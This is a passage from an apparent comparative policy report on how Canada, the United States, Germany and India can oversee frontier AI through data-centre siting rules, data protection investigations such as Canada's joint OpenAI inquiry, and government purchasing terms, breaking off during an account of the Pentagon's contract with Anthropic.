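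| **Environmental review** | Provinces; Ottawa for listed projects with federal effects | States that require it; federal agencies for their own decisions | Land and local offices, under federal and EU law | Mostly state-level authorities that the Union appoints |
| **Water** | Provinces | Mostly states | Land and local water offices, under federal law | States; a Union authority for groundwater in many of them |
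| **Tax incentives** | Both levels | All levels | Municipalities set the local business tax rate | States, and the Union for income tax |

### New York's pause

New York has gone further than any other American state in using these powers. Its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. For one year, the act would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits to new data centres of 20 megawatts or more.

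Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, which took effect immediately and covers data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that a member of her staff called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

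| | Executive Order 62 (in force) | The act (unsigned in early December) |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest site covered** | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| **What stops** | Discretionary permits from the state environment department | All new permits and approvals from that department |
| **How long** | Until the state finishes an environmental review | One year from signing |
| **Who escapes** | Projects whose applications were complete by 14 July; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Projects already under construction at signing; renewals and changes of existing permits |
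| **Lasting rules** | None yet; agencies must study costs, water and community payments | Public hearings, separate electricity rates, renewable power, local payments, labour standards |

The order has no end date. Hochul has said the pause will last up to a year, but it continues until the Department of Public Service completes its review of data centres' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The act's pause would end after a year, but the environmental report it requires could take 18 months, so permits might resume before the report is finished.

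The order also leaves a considerable gap, because it does not apply to local permits or to routine state approvals that officials must grant when an applicant meets fixed conditions. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they can redesign a project to stay below 50 megawatts or qualify for an exemption. The exemptions depend on a site's main use. The education exemption covers Empire AI, the state's university computing consortium, and the research exemption mentions quantum computing and biomedical research. A company training a frontier model might try to describe its site as a research facility, though a regulator would probably be sceptical if the company sold the model.

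New York's pause on new hyperscale data centres will probably have little effect on frontier training for now. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* counted four hyperscale data centres operating in the state and applications for 39 more. But the New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about a seventeenth of Virginia's 11,275. Industry lobbyists worry more that others will copy the pause. One told Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, that the real concern was "the precedent".

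In December the stricter act was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. New York governors usually call for bills in batches, and Hochul has often left controversial ones until late in the year (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The act's sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, resumed her campaign after the November elections (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push*, 2026), and by 2 December the bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). Once it arrives, Hochul has ten days to sign it, veto it, or sign it on condition that legislators accept amendments (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor's Approval*). Signing it conditionally would let her keep the 50-megawatt threshold and still give legislators the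 hearings and electricity rates they want.

### Other states and local governments

Legislators in 15 states had proposed data-centre moratoriums by July, but only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor. Maine's moratorium would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill, Newsday reports.

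States have moved much faster against subsidies. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) compared two sets of data-centre bills, most from state legislatures. In the set he reviewed in the summer of 2025, about 98 of 308 bills (32 percent) created or increased incentives. In the 2026 legislatures, about 54 of 473 (11 percent) did, and some of those rewarded developers for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, and sorting them takes some judgement, but the drop is too large for his sorting to explain.

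Only 47 bills had become law by the end of July. Of these, 16 imposed new rules on data centres, nine cut existing incentives and 12 called for data or a study. In New York, the Rockland County Business Journal reports that Hochul has been discussing ending the sales-tax exemption and other subsidies, which would need legislation.

Local governments have been more willing to stop construction outright, though there is no reliable total of how many have done so. A Bipartisan Policy Center report cited by S&P Global found 54 local moratoria in late July. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) gives the National League of Cities' count of 76 places that had at least attempted a pause or ban, most of them successfully. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* puts the number adopted above 100.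 *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) gives the highest figure, 222 by April 2026, but it also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and batteries, though most were on data centres.

Most of these measures are temporary. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause in June, and Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause for sites of 25 megawatts or more. The National League of Cities found only three permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, 2026) argues that a pause is useful only if officials use it to collect information. Many local governments seem to have acted in a hurry. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analysed, 59 percent did not define the land use they paused.

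A local government has only the powers its state has given it, so some cannot pause data-centre development. Virginia's supreme court ruled in 1975 that counties could not freeze development applications. Loudoun County, the largest data-centre market in the world, therefore concluded that it could not impose a blanket moratorium. It ended by-right approval instead, so each new data centre now needs a special exception. Pennsylvania also forbids local moratoria. In Texas, Hood County commissioners rejected a proposed pause after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no power to impose one (Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*).

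### What Washington can do without the states

The US government can avoid local zoning most easily by using its own land. It owns about 28 percent of the country's land, mostly in the West, and the Constitution lets Congress make rules for it. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), a case about wild burros, the Supreme Court held that those rules override conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

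State law can still apply on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that federal law displaced the state's land-use planning there, but they treated environmental protection separately. A developer leasing a federal site could therefore be exempt from county zoning and still need a state permit for its gas turbines. The state might also control its electricity supply.

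A federal government can set conditions when it leases out its land, and US President Joe Biden used that power for AI oversight. His January 2025 order offered federal sites for frontier data centres and required developers to evaluate the national-security implications of the models they developed there. Donald Trump revoked the order that July, before any such site had opened. No state or local siting measure described here goes as far as that order did, but its reach was limited because developers who disliked the terms could build on private land.

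The order that replaced Biden's directed agencies to offer federal land, exempt large data centres from federal environmental review where the law allowed, and speed up permits. Faster federal permits help less than the announcement suggested, because a data centre on private land without wetlands may need few federal approvals. The main federal review law applies only when a federal agency acts, for instance by leasing land or permitting construction in a wetland. State agencies issue most air permits, even under the federal Clean Air Act.

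Congress could override local zoning. Data centres serve customers across state lines, so the commerce power almost certainly covers their construction. A useful model is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves the siting of mobile-phone masts to local governments but forbids them to refuse a mast because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal standards. Congress could likewise let counties go on regulating noise and water while forbidding them to refuse a data centre because of the AI it runs. Under *Murphy*, the sports-betting case, Congress would have to give developers a right to build rather than order county boards to approve their projects.

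A US president alone cannot displace local authority over data centres. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* warns that the Trump administration wants to do so, and cites the reference to "generally applicable permitting reforms" in the December 2025 order. That phrase leaves room for a proposal to Congress, but the White House has otherwise accepted state control over where data centres go. Trump has mostly tried persuasion, saying at a White House event in the summer of 2026 that if he were a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" a big data centre.

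### Canada: federal principles, provincial permits

In Canada the national government has even less control over sites. Provinces own most public land, write the planning laws and create the municipalities that apply them. On 3 September 2026 the federal government published its Responsible Data Centre Development Principles, which set out five expectations. Data centres should:

- bring lasting local benefits, such as jobs and training;
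- avoid shifting electricity costs to other customers;
- minimise water use and environmental damage;
- tell residents about noise, emissions, power and water use, and respect local approval processes;
- have strategic value for Canada, including computing capacity.

The principles have 23 signatories, including at least four of the five leading frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian model developer Cohere. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*, the document contains no binding definitions and no penalties.

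The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the principles did not create a federal review or intrude on provincial and municipal authority. When asked whether Ottawa would hold the companies to their promises, he said the aim was a basic framework and that provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth". The Pembina Institute's *Federal data centre framework sets right direction* (2026) similarly predicts that success will depend on the provinces.

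Solomon's answer is sensible on zoning and electricity, but it doesn't explain why the government asked these companies for so little. The federal government doesn't need power over land to request a voluntary promise. It could have asked frontier developers to report large training runs at Canadian sites or to let evaluators test the resulting models. None of the five principles deals with either.

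Saskatchewan released its own framework around the same time. The law firm Blakes lists six principles in the framework: Canadian ownership, control over data, local jobs, an experienced operator, a private power supply and a single provincial office for applications. The province had more than 30 applications waiting. Municipalities appear to keep their planning powers, although the details are not yet public.

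The ownership principle could matter to frontier AI, since every leading developer is American. Saskatchewan says its "preferred partners" are Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada. But Blakes notes that the framework doesn't make clear whether this means the landlord or the tenant, or whether it is a firm requirement. If it covers only landlords, an American developer could rent the whole building from a Canadian company. The principle would then affect who collects the rent, but not which models the tenant trains.

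Canada's Impact Assessment Act gives Ottawa limited control over where data centres go. It applies mainly to types of project on a federal list, and the 2019 regulations do not list data centres. They do list new fossil-fuel power plants of 200 megawatts or more, so a data centre that builds a large gas plant could face a federal review that an identical one on the public grid would avoid. The minister can also bring an unlisted project under the act, but only over effects on federal subjects such as fisheries or Indigenous peoples. Parliament narrowed the act in 2024 to comply with a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, so a review could not easily become an inquiry into what an AI model might do.

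The Building Canada Act of 2025 lets the federal cabinet designate a project as in the national interest, and then treats the project as having already received most federal approvals. The act does not replace a provincial water licence or a municipal building permit. The cabinet also needs the province's written consent if the project falls within exclusive provincial jurisdiction. The act makes it easier for the federal government to approve a data centre, but does not let it impose one on an unwilling province. To do that, Parliament would have to declare the site a work for the general advantage of Canada.

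### Germany: a federal code and a municipal plan

Germany's Federal Building Code sets out the types of municipal plan, the procedure for adopting them and the grounds on which a municipality may act. The Länder and regional bodies make broader plans, which municipal plans must follow. Within those limits, each municipality decides what may be built where, and Article 28 of the Basic Law protects its right to manage local affairs.

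In Germany, a developer whose project fits the local plan and the Land's building rules has a legal right to a permit, so officials cannot refuse one just because they dislike the company. The municipality's main chance to influence the outcome comes earlier, when it writes the plan. If a developer applies for a site while a new plan is in preparation, the municipality can freeze construction there for two years and can normally extend the freeze by one more year. This works much like an American moratorium, except that the council must already have a reasonably definite idea of what it wants on the land. German courts reject a freeze whose only purpose is to keep something out.

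Frankfurt has used these powers to concentrate its data centres. Operators had been buying commercial land at prices that workshops and manufacturers could not match, while employing few people per hectare. In 2022 the city adopted a planning concept that directs new data centres into designated clusters and keeps them out of other commercial areas. Clusters also make it easier to pipe waste heat to nearby buildings. The concept does not itself bind landowners, so the city has to write it into the development plan for each area.

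Local tax rules give other German towns little reason to compete for such projects. Municipalities set the rate of the main local business tax, but when a company has sites in several towns, the towns normally share the revenue in proportion to the wages paid in each. A data centre has few staff, so it brings its town very little.

Large sites in Germany also need a permit for their emergency generators, because dozens of diesel engines together count as a substantial combustion plant. State (Land) authorities issue this permit under the federal pollution law. They check exhaust and noise, and must grant the permit if the plant meets the standards. Neither this permit nor the building permit involves a review of what the computers will train.

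### India: states that compete to say yes

Land is on India's State List, and state governments supply it to investors as well as zone it. Their industrial corporations assemble large plots, prepare them for construction and allot them at a price the state sets. A state can therefore offer a developer land, roads, water, tax refunds and help with permits as one package.

Google's project at Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh, shows how much a state may offer to attract a data centre. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub there, including a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus, with the Adani group and the telecoms company Airtel as partners. Andhra Pradesh provided about 480 acres across several sites. Priyank Kharge, the information-technology minister of neighbouring Karnataka, put the state's incentives at 22,000 crore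 rupees (about $2.5 billion) and said they included discounts on land and water and a full refund of the state's share of sales tax. Kharge was criticising the cost of a rival state's deal, so his total deserves some caution. Local activists objected to the project's use of water and farmland.

India's national government helped the states attract data centres rather than restraining them. Its budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres. The national government also sets the rules for environmental clearance, which large buildings need before construction starts. State-level authorities decide most of those cases, but the national government appoints their members.

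These arrangements would make it hard for a single Indian state to attach AI safety conditions to land. Andhra Pradesh could have asked Google for access to test the models trained at Visakhapatnam, but Google could have built in Tamil Nadu or Maharashtra instead, which also want data centres. The national government could impose the same condition in every state, so that companies could not avoid it by moving within India.

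### The reasons governments give

The official explanations for these measures are strikingly alike.

| Measure | Stated reasons | AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| **New York's executive order** | Electricity bills, grid reliability, water, noise, land | No |
| **New York's unsigned act** | Electricity bills, water, pollution, secrecy about local effects | No |
| **DeKalb County, Georgia (2025 pause)** | Diesel fumes, water, stormwater, noise, electricity rates | No |
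| **Charlotte, North Carolina** | Electricity and water prices | No |
| **Montgomery County, Maryland** | Electricity demand and rates, environment | No |
| **Canada's federal principles** | Electricity costs, water, local effects, benefits to Canada | No |
| **Saskatchewan's framework** | Pressure on the grid, Canadian ownership, control of data, jobs | No |
| **Frankfurt's planning concept** | Scarce commercial land, waste heat | No |

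Bernard found the same pattern across hundreds of American bills. He writes that many activists who fight a local data centre also dislike AI itself, but that this objection is almost entirely absent from state legislation. It appears mainly in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders has mentioned "existential threats" in support of a national moratorium bill.

The reasons officials give for opposing data centres may understate how much AI itself worries them. A county attorney will advise commissioners to cite noise and water because judges accept those grounds. But the stated reasons still affect what a developer has to fix. It can answer a complaint about noise with a wall and a complaint about electricity bills with a private power plant, without accepting any limits on the AI models it trains there.

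A local government that did cite AI risk would face different law in each country. American courts uphold zoning if its connection to public health, safety or welfare is "fairly debatable", a 1926 test that favours the local authority. A county might meet this test by arguing that a dangerous model threatens its residents along with everyone else, at least until Congress legislates on the subject.

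Canadian municipalities have less discretion. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, by five votes to four, that Vancouver could not boycott Shell over its business in South Africa, because the boycott's purpose lay outside the city's own affairs. In 2001 the Court let a Quebec town restrict pesticides to protect its residents' health. A town that refused a data centre because of AI risk would have to persuade judges that its decision was more like the pesticide restriction than the Shell boycott. In Germany a refusal on those grounds would almost certainly fail, because a municipal plan must serve the town's orderly development, and a model's danger does not depend on where in the town it was trained.

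## Data protection: several regulators over one AI developer

Data protection law applies even to AI developers with no site in the country, because it protects the people whose information they use. A town council, by contrast, has power only over developers that want to build there. Developers train language models on trillions of words of web text, which contains names, opinions and medical histories, so nearly all of them handle personal data about people in all four countries.

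A developer first needs a legal basis for collecting personal data. In Germany and the rest of the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override people's rights. AI developers commonly rely on this clause. Canadian laws require consent by default. India's law does too, but exempts information that people have made public about themselves. Most American state privacy laws also exempt publicly available information.

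Developers must also tell people what they collect and answer requests to see or correct it. If a company breaks the GDPR, a regulator can order it to stop using the data and fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator asked a court to stop the social network X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

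Deleting data is much harder once training is over. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI explained that training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers and that no record shows which text changed which number, so the company cannot remove one person's information from a finished model. It can block the information from the model's answers and filter it out of later training runs.

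A more drastic option is to order the developer to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that a regulator might order the deletion of an AI model trained on unlawfully collected data. A regulator would need a very strong case to order this for a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users.

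### Which oversight tasks data law can serve

Data protection law is most useful for finding out what a developer does. Regulators can demand documents about training data, interview staff and require some safeguards, such as a filter that hides names and phone numbers before training.

Data protection law is much less useful for learning about dangerous incidents. Under the GDPR, a company must normally report a personal data breach within 72 hours, but a model helping someone design a pathogen would not count as one. Even the theft of a model might not count, because regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data.

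Data law gives regulators no reason to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer could train a model on virology journal articles with every name removed and fully comply. A regulator can stop a company from using personal data, but the company can resume once it has cleaned up the data, and the model may be just as dangerous as before. In their report on OpenAI, the Canadian commissioners described foreseeable harms beyond privacy as outside their mandate.

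### Canada: one investigation under four laws

Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, covers companies' commercial use of personal information. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have similar laws that generally apply instead within those provinces, but data that crosses a provincial or national border stays under federal law. OpenAI serves the whole country from San Francisco, so it answers to the federal regulator and all three provincial ones.

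The federal commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023, after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. In May the commissioner replaced it with a joint investigation with the three provincial authorities, to pool their expertise and avoid duplicating work. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026.

OpenAI disputed the commissioners' authority. It argued that it had no staff or office in Canada before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Canadian law could not cover its earlier training. The commissioners replied that OpenAI had trained the models partly on Canadians' information and still kept that data. OpenAI also argued that the federal and British Columbian regulators could not both have jurisdiction. British Columbia's commissioner answered that the two laws were designed to work together and that a court of appeal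 had recently confirmed the office's role in another joint case.

The investigators interviewed OpenAI employees and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024. They also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. As a result, the commissioners could not directly check how well its privacy measures worked. A national AI regulator that had to test a foreign developer's model before release would face the same problem, unless it could keep the product off the market until the developer cooperated.

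All four offices found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information and had launched ChatGPT without proper rules for deleting data, but they disagreed about consent.

| Office | Did OpenAI have consent for web data? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal** | Not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; implied consent may be enough for newer models with better filters | Conditionally resolved |
| **British Columbia** | No; OpenAI did not meet the law's conditions for implicit consent | Unresolved |
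| **Alberta** | No; OpenAI did not meet the law's conditions for deemed consent or consent by notice | Unresolved |
| **Quebec** | OpenAI could not show that people had been properly informed or had agreed | Consent and retention unresolved; other findings conditionally resolved |

The regulators disagreed because their laws are worded differently. The federal commissioner could take into account that people now know more about AI and that OpenAI had reduced the risks. The laws of British Columbia and Alberta set specific conditions, such as requiring that the person gave the information voluntarily for the purpose in question. Someone who wrote a product review in 2012, for example, did not write it to train ChatGPT. The two provincial offices concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data. Taken literally, this makes the usual way of training a language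 model unlawful in both provinces.

Both offices can issue binding orders, but neither ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. In 2021 British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered the face-recognition company Clearview AI to stop collecting images of their residents and delete those it held. With OpenAI they relied on recommendations and monitoring instead. The commissioners had asked OpenAI to "untrain" its models or show why it could not. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but agreed to give clearer notices, make it easier for users to read their own data, and tighten its controls on old datasets.

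According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI had three months to make some of these changes and six to make others. The later deadline passed on 6 November 2026. OpenAI must send the four offices quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

The investigation took three years, and by the time it ended OpenAI had retired both models. The federal commissioner was much faster with Grok, opening an investigation into sexualised deepfakes in January 2026 and finding a violation of privacy law by June (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). But the Grok case raised a narrower question, so the difference in speed is only weak evidence that involving four regulators slowed the OpenAI investigation.

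The joint investigation shows that separate regulators can gather evidence together and negotiate with one company, but not that they can reach the same decision under different laws. A single national regulator would have been more consistent but probably no stricter, because the federal office reached the most lenient conclusion and cannot issue binding orders or fines under PIPEDA. Bill C-27 would have let it issue orders, and its successor, Bill C-36, may still do so.

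### Germany: one regulation, eighteen authorities

The GDPR applies throughout the EU, but in Germany the Länder enforce it against most companies. Martini and Botta (2022), in *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht*, count eighteen data protection authorities: one in each Land, a second in Bavaria, and the federal commissioner (BfDI), who supervises federal bodies and a few industries such as telecommunications.

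A company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, that country is Ireland. A company with no EU base can face every national and Land authority separately. This difference largely explains how the German authorities handled three AI cases.

When ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI had no EU establishment. In April 2023 several German Länder authorities, coordinating through their joint conference, sent the company similar lists of questions about its training data and legal basis. OpenAI moved its European operations to an Irish company in February 2024, and Ireland's regulator took over as lead authority. The German authorities could still contribute to European decisions but no longer directed the case.

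Meta announced that it would train AI on European adults' public posts from 27 May 2025. The Irish regulator, which was already Meta's lead supervisor, let the plan go ahead. Hamburg's commissioner, who is responsible for Meta's German office, began an urgent procedure that could have banned the use of Germans' data for three months. A Cologne court then rejected a consumer group's request to stop the training, and Hamburg dropped its case on the day the training was due to start. A Land authority can therefore act against a frontier developer in an emergency, but its position is weak when the lead regulator and a German court both disagree with it.

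DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU base. In May 2025 Berlin's commissioner asked it to withdraw its apps from Germany or meet EU rules on sending data to China. DeepSeek did not comply. In June, after consulting three other Länder authorities, Berlin reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged both companies to review the apps but not to remove them. The report could not affect the model itself, because DeepSeek had published it for anyone to download.

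The joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, helps the authorities agree, but its guidance does not legally bind them. Federal law does require them to settle on one German position in European procedures, by majority vote if necessary. In July 2024 Hamburg's commissioner argued that large language models contain no personal data, which would mean nobody could demand to have data deleted from one. That December, the European board rejected such a general rule and told regulators to examine each model.

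Businesses have long complained about such differences. Bitkom (2025), the digital industry association, blames the current system for conflicting interpretations and slow coordination. The Länder authorities dispute this, and their *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2026) lists the charge of inconsistency among the "myths" about their work.

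#### Two plans for reform

On 2 December 2026 the federal cabinet adopted a two-page plan to move data protection supervision of businesses "as completely as possible" to the BfDI. The Länder would still supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial organisations such as clubs. According to KIberblick's *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (2026), the government relies mainly on its power over economic and employment law and believes it does not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Länder. The plan is not yet a bill, but the government intends to change the law in 2027.

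The Länder authorities call the plan legally untenable and expensive, Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. They are probably wrong that the constitution rules out any transfer. The legal opinion in Landtag NRW's *Stellungnahme 18/3892* concludes that Article 87(3) of the Basic Law would allow the federation to give this work to the BfDI.

Their point about cost is stronger. They estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, while a former federal commissioner estimated that it would need between the high tens and the low hundreds of extra staff. The cabinet's plan gives no figure and depends on funding. If the office took on the work without enough staff, supervision would become more uniform but weaker.

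The Bundesrat adopted a rival bill in July. The *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2026) would let the joint conference make majority decisions that bind its members, with one vote for each Land and one for the federation. If one authority had assessed a system, the others would have to accept the result when another organisation used the system without major changes. The federal government objects that the bill might mix federal and Land administration in a way the constitution forbids, and might infringe the independence that EU law guarantees each regulator.

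Neither plan would change much for OpenAI, Google or Meta, since Ireland's regulator would still take the lead. Centralisation would matter more for a company like DeepSeek, which would face one German authority with the staff to pursue it instead of several that had to agree on how to act.

### India: a national law that starts slowly

India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. It applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India, and a single national board will enforce it with fines of up to 250 crore rupees (about $28 million). Unlike the GDPR, it has no general clause on legitimate interests.

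The act's exemption for public information helps AI developers considerably. If a woman in Pune posts about her illness on an open website, a developer may use the post without her consent, but the exemption does not normally apply if her neighbour posts about her illness. A developer that scrapes billions of pages can hardly tell the two kinds of post apart. It might also rely on a separate exemption for research, if it meets government standards and does not use the data to make decisions about particular people.

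The national government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and they take effect in three stages. The provisions that create the board applied at once. Registration of "consent managers", services that help people give and withdraw consent, was to begin a year later. Most duties on companies start in May 2027, so the board cannot yet fine a developer for breaching them.

Two provisions could serve AI oversight more directly. The government may designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary", which must carry out yearly audits and check that its algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights under the act. The national government may also block a company's service if the board has fined the company at least twice and advises blocking the service in the public interest. Both powers concern personal data, but the second would give India strong leverage over a foreign developer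 with many Indian users.

States have almost no part in this system. They appoint no data regulators and cannot set stricter rules for training data. They still decide how their own departments collect and share information under the national act, so a state could refuse to give its health or land records to a developer.

### The United States: state laws and California's AB 2013

Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. About twenty states have their own, which mostly let residents see and delete the data a company holds about them. Because these laws usually exempt public information, they protect a user's chats better than an old forum post. They can also apply to foreign companies. In February 2025, for example, Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into DeepSeek's privacy practices.

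California has added a law aimed at training data itself. Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the data they used. The summary must cover:

- where the datasets came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include personal information or copyrighted material;
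- when the developer collected them, and how it cleaned or changed them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated.

The law applies to systems of any size released or substantially changed since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it does not require a list of individual works. It also exempts some security systems and systems built for national defence that only federal bodies can use. The summaries are of limited value for safety oversight because the law does not require a developer to specify whether "scientific articles" means astronomy or the genetics of dangerous viruses.

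Elon Musk's xAI sued California over its AI training-transparency law, arguing that the law forces the company to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November.

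The ruling will also matter for SB 53, whose safety frameworks face a similar free-speech objection. If the court finds that even AB 2013's factual summaries violate free speech, SB 53 will be at serious legal risk. If California wins, SB 53 will be only somewhat safer, because a framework looks more like opinion than a factual summary does. Congress could also make the dispute irrelevant by preempting AB 2013, as the federal draft of June 2026 would probably have done.

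### Speed, consistency and power over foreign developers

| | Speed | Consistency | Main power over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Three years for the OpenAI case | Shared evidence, different conclusions on consent | Binding orders from provinces; federal recommendations, which a court can enforce |
| **United States** | Disclosure before release in California; investigations vary | Differs by state | State lawsuits; federal action against unfair or deceptive practices |
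| **Germany** | Days or weeks in an emergency; much longer when Ireland leads | One regulation, with some differences in interpretation | Orders and large fines |
| **India** | Most duties start in May 2027 | One law and one board | Fines; blocking after repeated penalties |

Speed depends more on whether any regulator can act before its investigation ends than on how many regulators there are. In March 2023 Italy's data regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Canada's federal commissioner opened an investigation within days of the Italian order but had no comparable power.

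India will probably have the most consistent system, since states cannot depart from the national rule. In Canada and the United States, the strictest province or state can set the standard for everyone, because a developer trains one model for all its customers, but only if the strict regulator enforces its rule. British Columbia and Alberta made the toughest findings against OpenAI, but the company's main concessions follow the federal commissioner's more flexible approach.

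The power of all these regulators over a foreign developer depends on the company wanting to keep its local users, so the EU has far more influence than Alberta. This also means an order can shut down a chatbot in one country while the developer keeps training its successor abroad.

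## Government purchasing, grants and public compute

A government can also influence a developer by paying it. If it has the money and a willing supplier, it can sign a contract even where its legislature may lack the constitutional power to pass a law. For example, it is uncertain whether Canada's Parliament may license frontier training, but a federal ministry or a province can refuse to buy a model unless the developer hands over its safety tests. Recipients of grants and subsidised computing likewise accept conditions in return for the support.

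Courts intervene when a government uses a contract to control conduct that has little to do with what it is buying. In the United States, the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict a state when it buys or sells goods itself. In 1980 the Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve cement from a state-owned plant for its residents during a shortage. But in 1986 the Court struck down a Wisconsin law against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The justices saw the ban as punishment, which Congress had left to a federal agency. By the same reasoning, California may demand tests of a model it buys, but might not be able to boycott a developer for breaking a future federal AI law. Since 1996 the Court has also barred governments from ending a contract in retaliation for the contractor's views on public affairs.

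In Canada, trade agreements between the provinces and with other countries require open competition for larger contracts, with exceptions for national security. German buyers must follow EU procurement law, under which contract conditions must relate to the purchase. A German ministry could therefore require tests of the model it is buying, but probably not of every other model the supplier trains. The EU's Court of Justice enforced EU limits on contract conditions strictly in 2008, when it ruled against Lower Saxony for making building contractors pay locally agreed wages. In India, Article 298 of the constitution lets the Union and the states make contracts for any purpose, but they must treat bidders equally. India's Supreme Court has held since 1975 that a government must hear a company before blacklisting it.

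### What the US government asks of AI suppliers

US federal purchasing terms mostly protect the government as a user. Under White House guidance from April 2025, agencies must test AI before using it in high-stakes decisions, and contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. An executive order in July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. None of these terms requires a developer to show that its model is safe to release to the public.

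The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid any military use that the law allows. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause in March. Under both clauses, developers would have to remove restrictions, the opposite of what a frontier-safety law would require.

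### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already a large supplier when Hegseth issued his order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in those terms, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of shutting it off.

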